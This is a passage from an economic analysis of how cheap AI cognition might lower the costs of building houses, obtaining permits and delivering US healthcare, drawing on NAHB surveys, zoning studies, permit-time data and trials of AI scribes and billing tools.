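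Calculation can most obviously save material in the structure. Foundations and framing cost $115,700 in the survey's average house, so a 10% cut through better engineering would save about $11,600. Interior and exterior finishes cost more, about $161,000, but an engineer's calculations can't reduce the area of wall that needs paint, and buyers choose many finishes for their looks.

Faster building saves interest, but the builder's whole financing cost in the survey, excluding financing for the lot, is $10,220. Finishing the house in half the time might save $5,000. Adding the savings from the slimmer structure brings the total to about $17,000, less than a third of the $54,000 that σ = 0.3 requires. Saving the remaining $38,000 would require cutting physical work on site by almost a quarter.

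A 60% rise in productivity would be more than enough to achieve that, because the same house would take 37.5% fewer hours to build. But D'Amico and colleagues attribute that gain to larger firms, which they say depend on larger projects and therefore on permission. At today's project sizes, and with labour hours that have not fallen since 1962, the fixed-proportions figure of 23% looks like a better guide than 31%. That judgement is an extrapolation from a period when detailed design was expensive, and free design may lead builders to methods they never had reason to try.

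### Building houses in factories

Building in a factory is the most familiar way to cut hours on site. Factory workers repeat the same operation with specialised equipment, out of the rain. The case for factories is stronger when crews are hard to find, and NAHB reported, based on its September 2026 survey, that labour shortages in home building were becoming more widespread.

Potter finds that factory building has generally not brought large savings. The manufacturer has to divide the house into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them for the journey and join them at the site, none of which a conventional builder does. Because the pieces are bulky, a factory can economically serve only sites within about a day's drive. The whole American market for single-family houses is around a million a year, compared with 15 million cars. Even makers of mobile homes, a standardised product, use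 dozens of factories that each serve a small area.

Factories already make many of the house parts that are easy to ship, including roof trusses, windows and most kitchen cabinets. On site, drywall replaced plaster, which took more labour, and crews got power tools. Potter points out that construction costs kept rising through these changes, although they might have risen faster without them.

Attempts to industrialise home building further have often failed. The US federal government tried around 1970 through Operation Breakthrough, without lasting success. Katerra, a Californian start-up founded in 2015, raised about $2 billion to design, manufacture and assemble buildings within one company, and filed for bankruptcy in 2021. One case isn't enough to tell whether bad management or bad economics was to blame, but any firm that ships large sections of buildings has to pay for transport and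 reassembly.

Cheap machine cognition would help factories build for different sites and building codes. A factory could adapt its standard house to each plot, and software could turn the new drawings into cutting instructions without an engineer. One production line could then serve more of the jurisdictions within its delivery range, spreading the cost of its machines over more houses. The trucks, the extra framing and the crane at the site would cost about the same as before.

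## Land prices and permission to build

Cheaper drawings, materials and site work lower the cost of building a house, but in some cities the price to buyers might hardly fall. The median house in the San Francisco area was worth about $800,000 in 2013. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2017) estimates that the physical cost of building it was about $193,000. The paper calculates that it should have sold for about $282,000 with land at an ordinary price and a normal profit for the builder.

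Production cost here means what it takes to get a house built, including enough profit to keep builders in business. Scarcity rent is the part of the price above production cost, and it exists because supply cannot expand. In the San Francisco example it comes to about $518,000. Builders don't keep this rent, because they compete for plots and bid up the price of land. Glaeser and Gyourko's figures imply that the land under this house cost about $490,000, ten times what they would expect in a lightly regulated market.

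If AI cut the cost of building this house by 20%, or about $39,000, while the city allowed no additional homes, the same buyers would compete for the same number of houses, so the price would stay at $800,000. Builders could then afford to pay more for the plot. Its price would rise to about $529,000, and the landowner would get the whole saving.

In Atlanta the same saving would probably reach the buyer, because builders there respond to demand by building more houses. The median house there has sold for roughly its production cost since the 1980s. In San Francisco, the ratio of price to production cost rose from below two to more than five between 1997 and 2005, and the number of building permits did not increase.

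### Reading the burden of regulation from prices

Glaeser and Gyourko estimate production cost from a commercial database of building costs. They assume that land makes up 20% of the combined cost of land and construction, a rule of thumb from home builders, and add 17% for the builder's gross margin. They compare the result with what owners say their homes are worth. In 2013, about 74% of the urban homes in their sample were worth no more than 1.25 times their production cost, and 10% were worth more than double. Large scarcity rents were therefore limited to particular places, although prices have risen a good deal since.

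A high price relative to production cost doesn't show that regulation is to blame. Land near the centre of San Francisco would be scarce under any rules, because the city has water on three sides. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Building Restrictions on Housing Affordability* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2003), proposed telling scarce land from scarce permission by valuing the same land in two ways. Comparing similar houses on plots of different sizes shows what buyers pay for a slightly larger garden. Subtracting construction cost from the price of a house shows what they pay for the plot and the right to have a house on it.

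Without restrictions, a square foot of extra garden should be worth about as much as a square foot of land with a house on it. An owner who valued part of the garden at $20,000 would sell it to a builder who could pay $200,000 to put a house there. If the rules forbid splitting the plot, the gap can persist. Glaeser and Gyourko found that extra garden was often worth only about a tenth as much as land with a house on it, which suggests that the right to build is what is expensive.

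Gyourko and Krimmel (2020), in *The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values*, improved on this by using the prices that builders actually paid for vacant land between 2013 and 2018. They split the price of a house into three parts:

house price = construction cost + value of the land as garden + "zoning tax"

The zoning tax is the extra amount a builder pays for permission to build. The estimated tax on a quarter of an acre was more than $400,000 in the San Francisco area and between $150,000 and $200,000 in Los Angeles, New York and Seattle. It was small or negligible in a dozen other areas, including fast-growing ones such as Dallas, Phoenix and Nashville.

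These estimates probably attribute too much to regulation in some places. A strip of lawn behind an existing house may have no road access and be too narrow to build on, so its low value partly reflects its shape. The comparison with construction costs depends on the assumed quality of the house. When Glaeser and Gyourko assumed average instead of economy quality, the share of homes valued at more than 25% above production cost fell from 26% to 18%. Neither problem comes close to explaining a tenfold difference in land value. Some of the zoning tax may also be worthwhile if the rules spare neighbours crowding or noise, though Glaeser and Gyourko think the cost in the most expensive cities far exceeds any such benefit.

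### The case against supply limits

Three economists have challenged the usual explanation for why some American cities have become so much more expensive than others. That explanation relies on the elasticity of housing supply, the percentage by which the number of homes grows when prices rise by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, a 10% rise in prices brings 20% more homes. If strict building rules or steep hills lower it to 0.5, the same rise brings only 5% more. So when incomes grow, cities with less elastic supply should add fewer homes and have larger price increases.

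Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, compared American metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020, using four standard measures of how constrained housing supply is. They found that a given rise in income went with the same growth in house prices and in the number of homes, whether or not a city counted as constrained. House prices rose by about 2.4% a year after inflation in San Francisco and 1% in Houston, but income per person also grew faster in San Francisco, by 2.2% a year against 0.83%.

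Critics objected that the main measure of demand, a city's total income, depends on its population, which depends on how much housing the city allows. Louie and colleagues reply that prices and quantities would still move differently in the two kinds of city if their housing supply differed. They also get the same result when they use income per person, or the rise of remote work as a source of new demand.

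The finding concerns the growth of house prices, not their level, and San Francisco houses already sold for well above production cost in 2000. It also compares only whole metropolitan areas. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Louie and colleagues accept that rules can raise prices in particular neighbourhoods. They also acknowledge that the standard measures of supply may be poor, in which case the test shows little about supply.

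A comparison between cities would also miss the effect of rules that became stricter nearly everywhere. In *America's Housing Supply Problem*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) found that building has slowed sharply in Sunbelt areas such as Miami, Phoenix and Dallas, and that by the 2010s their housing stock was growing about as slowly as Los Angeles's. The country would have 15 million more homes if its housing stock had grown as fast after 2000 as in the previous two decades. They consider land-use regulation the most natural explanation but offer no new proof.

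The two sides disagree less about the effect of cheaper construction than about zoning. Louie and colleagues expect a new technique that made construction much cheaper to lower prices and increase the number of homes. If they are right that supply responds about equally everywhere, San Francisco buyers would get some of the saving from AI too. The example with a fixed number of homes is the extreme case.

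### Four costs that go by the name of regulation

Whether AI can reduce the cost of regulation depends on what a rule makes a builder do. Some rules require paperwork, such as the applications, drawings and studies needed to get permission. Some make the developer wait for officials to process an application, and during that time the developer pays interest and the project may fall through. Others set standards that make the building itself more expensive, for example by requiring thicker insulation. Others forbid some homes altogether, through caps on height or minimum plot sizes.

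NAHB again provides the most detailed American accounting. Lynch (2026), in *Government Regulation in the Price of a New Home*, estimates that regulation accounts for $131,734, or 26.4%, of the average new house price of $499,500. The table sorts the study's items into the four kinds, with fees and paperwork grouped together because the survey often combines them.

| Kind of cost | Items in the NAHB study | Amount | Share of price |
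|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and fees | Zoning application ($7,007), other fees, studies and compliance during land development ($10,755), builder's fees ($20,154) | $37,916 | 7.6% |
| Waiting | Delay during land development ($2,480) and construction ($1,632) | $4,112 | 0.8% |
| Required standards | Building-code changes of the past ten years ($40,288), architectural rules ($16,117), standards for plots and landscaping ($10,583), labour rules ($9,125) | $76,113 | 15.2% |
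| Outright limits | Land that the developer must give up or leave unbuilt | $13,593 | 2.7% |

More than half of the total pays for required standards. The largest item, changes to building codes over the past ten years, accounts for 8.1% of the price. Much of that money buys materials and site work, which may bring residents benefits such as lower heating bills or a safer house. The study counts only the costs, and Lynch says it does not argue for abolishing all regulation.

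NAHB lobbies for builders, and its members supplied the estimates. Only 54 of the 2,125 developers it contacted gave usable answers, so the figures for land development are uncertain. The 337 builders who answered the questions about construction are a better sample, but they still had to estimate what they would have built without the rules.

The survey measures very little of the cost of outright limits on what can be built. A developer can report the cost of leaving part of a site as a park, but the cost of a ban on apartment blocks appears only in the price of land. The 26.4% figure therefore leaves out most of what Gyourko and Krimmel call the zoning tax.

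Cheap cognition could directly reduce only a small part of the $131,734. The zoning application and the other fees, studies and compliance during land development come to $17,762, or 3.6% of the price. Some of that money goes to local governments, so the part that pays for desk work must be smaller. Even the full 3.6%, added to the 23% of a house's price that pays for cognitive labour in construction and selling, would bring the total to less than 27%.

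### What Los Angeles developers pay for a permit

Delay accounts for only 0.8% of the price in the NAHB study, but developers in Los Angeles pay large sums to avoid it. Some landowners there get a project fully approved and then sell the plot with its permits. The trade calls such plots "ready to issue". *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) uses this market to measure what permission is worth.

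Soltas and Gruber looked at plots that came up for sale more than once. Owners may seek permits for their best land, so simply comparing plots with and without permits would be misleading. If a plot was first listed without permits and later with them, they compared its change in price with the change over the same years for plots that never got permits. A plot's view and slope stay the same between listings, so they can't explain the difference. The researchers used a language model to identify which plots had permits from the estate agents' descriptions, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of its "fully approved" labels.

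Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or about $48 per square foot. Prices started to rise about two years before approval, when listings began to mention pending permits, and showed no unusual trend before that. The main threat to the result is that owners may have sought permits where land was becoming more valuable anyway, but allowing for neighbourhood price trends lowered the premium by only about six percentage points. Most sellers of approved plots appear to be specialists who buy land, obtain permits and resell, so the premium is probably close to a market price for doing this work and bearing its risk.

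Soltas and Gruber also calculate how much permitting contributes to the gap between house prices and construction costs. The median Los Angeles home sold for about 120% more than it would cost to build. If raw land costs $100 and approved land $150, permission makes up a third of the price of approved land. In their model, permitting therefore explains about a third of the gap. The rest comes from the scarcity of places where people want to live and of legal room to build there. Permitting alone can't explain prices in the most expensive neighbourhoods, which are more than four times construction costs.

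Permitting adds about 36% to construction cost on average, or roughly 16% of the price when houses sell for 2.2 times their construction cost. At a discount rate of 10% a year, waiting accounts for between about half and nine-tenths of that added cost, depending on which differences between projects the estimate adjusts for. Waiting would then make up 9% to 15% of the price of a Los Angeles home, more than ten times its share in the NAHB study.

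Most of that difference comes from what the two studies count as the cost of waiting. NAHB counts interest on a loan. Developers in its survey typically reported a delay of about seven months. They borrow 74% of their costs at about 7.5%, so the delay adds a little over 3% to the cost of buying and preparing the land. In Los Angeles, the median plot sold with permits had taken three years from purchase to approval. To earn 10% a year over that time, an investor must sell for 33% more than the purchase price, not counting the cost of applying for permits.

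Land also makes up a much larger share of the price in Los Angeles. NAHB puts the cost of buying and preparing the plot at about 14% of the house price, while Soltas and Gruber put approved land at more than half. The risk of failure adds to the difference, because NAHB surveyed people about houses that were built, whereas a developer who buys unapproved land may never get to build. Four years after purchase, projects that started with permits were about ten percentage points more likely to be finished than similar projects without them, and a smaller gap may persist after ten years.

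NAHB's figure is a reasonable estimate of loan interest on an ordinary American subdivision, but it is far too low as an estimate of the cost of slow approval in an expensive city.

### Permit times across the country

Los Angeles is an extreme case, but building is slow in other coastal cities too. *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?* (D'Amico, Soltas and Wang, 2026) uses permit records from 60 American cities from 2000 to 2025 to estimate how long the same standard project would take in each. A 20-unit apartment building takes an average of 4.6 years from application to completion in coastal cities such as Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco, compared with two years in Raleigh, Orlando or Phoenix. The wait for a permit accounts for between 30% and 43% of the gap between the slowest and fastest cities. The rest arises after approval, so building in the slow cities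 would still take much longer even if permits were instant.

Each additional year of waiting for an apartment permit is associated with 39% higher rents and nearly four fewer homes permitted per 1,000 residents each year, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow to Permit, Slow to Build* (2026). These are correlations, and the delays may not be the cause. The paper also reports that land is more expensive in cities with slow permitting, although delays should make it cheaper by reducing the profit from building. Perhaps attractive cities become expensive first, and their residents then demand more reviews.

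Permit times roughly doubled between 2000 and 2023. An apartment project had a 71% chance of approval within six months in 2000 and a 44% chance in 2025. Computers made it far easier to draw, send and store plans over that period, but these gains did not by themselves make approval faster. Permit times have fallen somewhat since 2023. AI tools arrived in the same years, but so did many state and local reforms, and higher interest rates may have reduced the number of applications waiting for review.

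### What AI can speed up

With by-right approval, officials must issue a permit if a project meets the written rules. With discretionary review, they can refuse the project or attach conditions, either on their own or at a public hearing. Los Angeles uses both. The building department's technical check is by right, but projects that have at least 50 homes or ask for a zoning exception first need discretionary approval from the planning department. Opponents can appeal that decision to a commission of political appointees, which holds public hearings.

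By-right checking suits AI well. A program can check whether a stairway is wide enough or a wall is too close to the boundary, and applicants can fix mistakes before submitting their plans. How much time this saves depends on what is delaying the permit. Suppose plans wait ten weeks for a review that takes four hours. Software that cuts the review to one hour might shrink the queue a great deal, because each reviewer could handle more plans. It would save little if the plans were waiting for the fire department, the electricity company or the applicant's corrections. The useful measure of AI plan checking is therefore the total time from application to permit, compared with similar projects that did not use it, rather than the time the software takes to read a drawing.

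Cheap machine cognition also helps the applicant. Soltas and Gruber estimate that architecture and engineering before construction cost 12.6% of the value of raw land, and that permit fees add 1.2%. If the drawings and reports became free, the 50% premium might fall to around 37%. For a five-year project in Los Angeles, preparing the application typically takes about six months and review takes another 18, so faster drafting would mostly shorten the first six months.

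Discretionary decisions are harder to speed up because the delay often comes from disagreement. AI can summarise a thousand public comments overnight, but it can't settle whether a street should have a six-storey building. In Los Angeles, about three-quarters of projects with five or more homes go through some form of state environmental review, and opponents appeal one in five of these reviews.

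AI also makes it cheaper to challenge a project. A neighbour who once needed a lawyer to find a weakness in a traffic study can now use a model to look for one, and by late 2025 a British service called Objector was selling AI-written objections to planning applications. Officials may have to answer each point, so many well-argued objections could lengthen the review even if AI drafts the answers. Objections would matter much less under by-right approval, because officials cannot refuse a project that meets the rules. How much time AI saves will depend partly on whether legislators move projects from discretionary review to by-right approval.

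Faster approval could increase building substantially. Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, studied 2,677 apartment projects that Los Angeles permitted between 2010 and 2022. Approval took about 37% of the nearly four years that a project needed. They estimate that making approval 25% faster and more predictable would raise the rate of housing production by 11.9% just by letting developers finish current projects sooner and start on the next. The increase is 33% when they include projects that would become worth starting. Both estimates come from a simulation, and the larger one depends on how developers respond to higher expected profits. But Soltas and Gruber note that the city's latest permitting reforms had little visible effect on construction.

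Faster approval and construction would benefit landowners first. Soltas and Gruber calculate that if Los Angeles approved and built as fast as Raleigh and Fort Worth, the saving would equal 21% of construction costs, and land prices could rise by as much as 25%. Buyers and renters would gain only as the additional homes came onto the market.

### Rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires

The fires of January 2025 destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in Los Angeles County. Their owners already had the land, as in Altman's example of the robot-built house. Within days, Governor Gavin Newsom suspended the state's environmental and coastal reviews for owners rebuilding what had burned, which removed much of the discretionary stage of permitting. In April the state announced that the city and county would get free AI software from Archistar to check plans against local codes.

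By the first anniversary of the fires, local governments had issued more than 2,000 rebuilding permits, but only a handful of houses were finished. This is weak evidence against the waivers or the software, because owners first had to clear debris and choose a design, and a house then takes many months to build. In Soltas and Gruber's data, only about 45% of the projects on land with permits were complete four years after the sale. The advantage of having a permit appeared between one and three years after purchase, so completions in 2027 and 2028 will be a fairer test than the first year's.

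Owners with a permit also need enough money to rebuild. If an insurer pays $600,000 towards a house that costs $900,000 to rebuild, the owner has to find $300,000 however quickly the city approves the plans. AI could help the owner document the loss and challenge the insurer's estimate, though the insurer can use AI too. Thousands of owners rebuilding at once also need the same framers, roofers and electricians, so faster permits may lengthen the wait for a crew or raise what crews charge. If many approved plots are still empty in 2028, shortages of money and labour will be more likely causes than the time it took to check the plans.

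## Paperwork, diagnosis and hands-on care in healthcare costs

Healthcare involves much more cognitive labour than building a house does. A doctor spends most of a consultation talking and deciding, and clerks at the clinic and the insurer then process the bill. But much of the clerks' work is arguing with each other about money, and reducing one side's cost of arguing doesn't help much if the other side's cost falls too.

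Americans spent $5.3 trillion on healthcare in 2024, or 18% of GDP, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare (public insurance for older people), projects $5.7 trillion for 2025, according to the American Hospital Association. The table divides most of the 2024 spending by the kind of work or goods it bought, in billions of dollars. Clinical judgement means diagnosing, choosing a treatment and explaining it.

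| Type of spending | Total | Administration | Clinical judgement | Hands-on work | Supplies, buildings, profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,630 | 330 | 160 | 620 | 520 |
| Physicians and clinics | 1,110 | 280 | 390 | 240 | 200 |
| Retail prescription drugs | 470 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 380 |
| Nursing homes and home care | 390 | 60 | 20 | 230 | 80 |
| Dentists, therapists, equipment and other care | 910 | 140 | 140 | 360 | 270 |
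| Insurance administration | 370 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 4,880 | 1,160 | 730 | 1,470 | 1,520 |

The totals for the five types of care come from the national accounts. Care of all kinds makes up 85.4% of health spending, according to the AMA's *More utilization drives U.S. health spending to nearly $5.3 billion*. Running insurance companies and public programmes, including insurers' profits, has taken about 7% of health spending in recent years, which gives the $370 billion figure. The table leaves out roughly $400 billion for public health, research and construction. It counts drug spending mostly as supplies, although part of that money pays for research and trials.

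The split within each row is a rough estimate because the accounts record who received the money, not what kind of work it paid for. The total for administration is at least plausible, since AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts it at more than $1 trillion a year.

Administration and clinical judgement together make up 39% of the total cost of care. Making both free would cut that cost by 39% if care uses its inputs in fixed proportions, and by about half if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3. If the estimates in both columns are a quarter too high, their combined share is 31%.

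A well-known earlier estimate was much lower. *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (Sahni, Stern, Zemmel and Cutler, 2023) calculated that AI could save 5–10% of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. It counted only specific uses of then-current technology that organisations could adopt within five years. AI can now do far more of the work than the paper assumed, so the figure is out of date as a ceiling. It still looks too optimistic as a forecast, because hospitals and insurers have since adopted many of these tools and nobody has yet shown that the system as a whole spends less.

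### A consultation and a hospital stay

Cognition's share of the cost varies greatly between kinds of care. Suppose a routine consultation costs $150, a little more than Medicare pays for a moderately complex visit, and half of that pays the doctor. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, reports that clinicians who later adopted AI spent about 2.7 hours writing notes for every eight hours of appointments. They also worked on records for 3.5 hours outside their scheduled time. Notes therefore took about 23% of an 11.5-hour working day, which represents $17 of the doctor's $75. Billing adds about $20, the figure Tseng, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) measured for primary care visits at one academic health system. Reception, scheduling and other desk work might cost another $15.

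Suppose a hospital stay is billed at $15,000, split in the same proportions as the hospital row above. American doctors usually bill separately for hospital work, so the judgement in this bill is mostly that of nurses, pharmacists and other hospital staff.

| | Consultation | Hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, including notes | $52 | $3,000 |
| Clinical judgement | $45 | $1,500 |
| Hands-on work | $28 | $5,700 |
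| Supplies, buildings, profit | $25 | $4,800 |
| Price today | $150 | $15,000 |
| Price with free cognition, fixed proportions | $53 | $10,500 |
| Price with free cognition, σ = 0.3 | $34 | $9,000 |

The consultation becomes 65% to 77% cheaper, while the hospital stay becomes only 30% to 40% cheaper. To lower the cost of the stay from $10,500 to $9,000, the hospital would have to use its nurses and beds better, for example by sending patients home sooner. If the stay lasts five days and each day costs the same, patients would need to leave about 17 hours earlier. The last day is usually the cheapest, so discharging patients that much earlier would save less than this estimate.

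### What AI note-taking has saved

Doctors have adopted AI fastest for writing notes. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the record, which the doctor corrects and signs. Every large health system in a survey cited in *Administrative AI* (2026) had adopted AI tools for documentation. The paper comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology.

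Two randomised trials found modest savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial in which 238 physicians received one of two AI scribes or worked as usual. One scribe cut note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other had no significant effect. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

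The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave an AI scribe to 66 clinicians in three waves. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reported about 20 minutes less note-writing per eight-hour day. Burnout also fell, which may save money if fewer doctors leave. The health system then expanded the AI scribe to 556 clinicians and cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35. That lowered its costs by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who gave up a human scribe, but few doctors have one to replace.

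Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of appointments, about a tenth of their note-writing time, but their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Most adopters had chosen to use the tool, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, although the time savings are similar to those in the trials. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of about 73 seconds per patient in an emergency department.

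Sixteen minutes is about 2% of the 11.5-hour working day, so it is worth less than $2 on the $150 consultation, before the clinic pays for the software. For a doctor with 20 hours of appointments a week, the saving is roughly 30 hours a year. PHTI cites only about two hours a year, from a large health system's first year with scribes. By either estimate, the saving is still far below the $17 that notes cost, partly because doctors have to read and correct what the software writes.

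### When both sides think more cheaply

Contested cognition is thinking work done against an opponent. If only one side can do it more cheaply, that side wins more often, but if both can, they may spend as much as before and get the same result.

A model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how this can happen. Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute a $1,000 bill, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arguments made. If each argument costs c, a hospital that makes x arguments against the insurer's y can expect to gain

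1,000 · x/(x + y) − c·x

The hospital keeps adding arguments until the next one would cost as much as it could expect to win by it. The insurer does the same, so they make equal numbers of arguments and each spends

c·x = 1,000/4 = $250

When the hospital and the insurer pay the same price per argument, that price doesn't affect how much they spend. They exchange 10 arguments at $50 each or 1,000 at 50 cents each, and the hospital wins half the time in both cases. If only the hospital's arguments become ten times cheaper, it wins 91% of its disputes, and each side spends about $83. Once the insurer buys the same software, each side spends $250 again.

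Disputes over insurance claims often have a right answer, which limits how much extra arguing can achieve. If an insurer rejects a claim because of a mistyped date of birth, one correction settles the dispute, and software that makes the correction saves everyone money. How much AI saves therefore depends on what share of disputes are about facts rather than judgement.

### Insurers' approval decisions

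Most American insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before certain scans, operations and drugs. PHTI reports that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30. Requirements differ widely among insurers. Of the more than 5,000 procedures that need approval from at least one of four major insurers, only 3% need it from all four.

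At a PHTI workshop in January 2026, several participants described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges questions and answers. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". These are anonymous accounts, not measurements, but PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had reduced the average cost of a claim once the cost of the software was included. If AI cuts the cost of a round from $70 to $17.50, four rounds still cost $70.

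Cheaper appeals could also raise spending on treatment. Insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients and doctors appeal only 12% of denials, but 82% of those appeals succeed. That makes 120 appeals and about 98 reversals per 1,000 denials. If software appealed the other 880 and succeeded half as often, insurers would have to pay for about 360 more treatments. Many of those treatments would be necessary, though some would have little value.

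Prior authorization may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5%. That could save an insurer that pays $1 billion a year in claims up to $50 million, enough to review a million requests at $50 each. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to answer better appeals with better reviews. Medicare has rarely required prior authorization in its traditional programme, but it is now testing an AI-assisted version for a few services that it considers prone to waste.

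The most encouraging results involve requests denied for missing information. Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, says that a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic reduced denials for missing information by 68% and appeals by 88%. PHTI notes that Optum reported these results itself and that the pilot was narrow. The results are still plausible, since both sides want the form complete. A federal rule requires many insurers to offer electronic approval systems by January 2027, which should help with such requests, but each insurer can still decide which treatments it considers necessary.

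### Better notes and bigger bills

An AI scribe can also raise what a doctor charges. American office visits have five billing levels, and the top ones require a note that documents a complicated case. According to Advisory Board (2026), fuller notes let doctors bill at level 4 or 5 for work they might previously have billed lower, and scribes often suggest codes doctors would have left out. Hospitals have a similar incentive. They usually receive a fixed payment for each stay, which rises when the record lists complicating diagnoses, according to *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents a large group of insurers.

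Studies of doctors' bills give mixed results. UCSF researchers found that physicians who adopted AI scribes billed 5.8% more relative value units, the points that determine Medicare payments, while their visits rose by 2.8%, so about half of the increase came from more visits and half from more billing per visit. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* reports that billing rose at the health system Providence but the number of daily appointments did not change.

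In the five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues, revenue rose by only $167 a month per adopter. Two extra visits a month, at typical Medicare rates of around $90 to $130, would bring in that much even if coding stayed the same. Academic centres may have less to gain from better notes if their coding was already thorough.

HLTH (2026) reports a larger change, from an analysis by the company Trilliant Health. At six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. But PHTI notes that visits had already been moving to higher levels for a decade, partly because patients are older and sicker, so the scribes can't explain the whole increase.

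In early 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) attributed about $2.3 billion of nationwide spending over roughly three years to hospitals' AI-assisted medical coding. In September, it estimated that this coding had cost its own plans an extra $942 million over two years, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. In one of BCBSA's examples, some hospitals recorded anaemia after childbirth much more often without giving the additional transfusions it expected.

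Hospitals and software vendors reply that the old records were incomplete. Mild anaemia doesn't require a transfusion, so a rise in diagnoses without more transfusions could mean that hospitals used to overlook mild cases. The American Hospital Association calls the insurers' accusations unsubstantiated. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's vice president of clinical affairs conceded that some of the new coding may be correct, though she thought inflated coding more likely.

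Insurers pay more in either case. If they set their rates when doctors recorded only some of their patients' problems, complete records raise the bill for the same care unless the rates change. Some insurers now use software to move expensive claims down a level, a practice called downcoding. PHTI warns that across-the-board cuts could hurt small and rural providers that never adopted the AI tools and so never received the higher payments.

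### Whether AI has raised total spending

Olsen (2026) reports in *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* that nearly 70% of health plans in a PwC survey named providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs for the next year. Insurers negotiate rates with the providers they are blaming, so they have reason to emphasise this. But according to Advisory Board, PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, said that investors and providers also agreed in private that AI scribes were increasing the intensity of billing.

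The measured amounts are still small. BCBSA's $2.3 billion over three years is less than $1 billion a year, or about 0.05% of US hospital spending. Total health spending rose by around $350 billion in 2024. Inpatient costs per member rose 9% between 2023 and 2024, and BCBSA attributes about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding. That effect is much larger, but it includes coding changes unrelated to AI.

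No study has yet measured AI's effect on total spending. Pearson acknowledged to Axios that good data for 2025 did not exist yet. In July 2026, *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US government's auditor, GAO, called the overall effect uncertain. The University of Minnesota is due to complete the first nationwide study of scribes and spending in December 2026. The evidence so far suggests that AI has raised some bills without lowering the cost of care, and that it explains very little of the recent growth in spending.

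### Licences, liability and fixed prices

Clinical judgement is mostly uncontested, because patient and doctor both want the right diagnosis. The main obstacles to using AI for it are legal. State laws generally reserve diagnosis and prescribing for licensed people, so a patient usually needs a licensed person's approval to buy a prescription drug, however good an AI's advice is.

Utah has made two narrow exceptions. Since January 2026 it has let an AI from the start-up Doctronic renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, initially for $4 a renewal. In October a second pilot began, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every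 prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. Beyond that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Staged supervision determines how cheap the service can become. Suppose a physician earns $150 an hour and takes three minutes to check a prescription. Checking every patient's prescription costs $7.50 per patient, probably far more than running the AI, while checking one in 20 costs about 38 cents per patient on average. If a state permanently required a physician to approve every prescription, most of the remaining cost would stay. Acne creams and repeat prescriptions are among the easier cases, though, so the pilots will show little about whether AI can safely diagnose a patient with chest pain.

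Liability also keeps doctors involved. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, points out that every note an AI scribe writes carries the physician's signature. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Physicians in the two-scribe trial said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". A careful doctor who has to answer for the result will spend time checking it. If checking takes a third as long as doing the work, free AI still leaves $15 of the consultation's $45 judgement cost.

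Even when AI lowers a clinic's costs, the savings may not reach patients. Medicare sets its fees by formula, and private insurers negotiate theirs in advance, so a clinic that halves its costs keeps the difference until the fees change. In its 2026 fee schedule, Medicare cut part of its payment for many procedures and tests by 2.5%, on the assumption that doctors had become more efficient, but exempted office visits. Participants in PHTI's workshop generally favoured lowering prices to reflect what AI does. PHTI calls payment policy the strongest tool for turning efficiency into savings for the whole system.

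Payment per visit also discourages clinics from letting AI replace visits. A clinic that answers a patient's question with free software instead of a $150 appointment loses $150 in revenue. An organisation paid a fixed annual sum per patient gains from the same substitution.

### If patients ask an AI first

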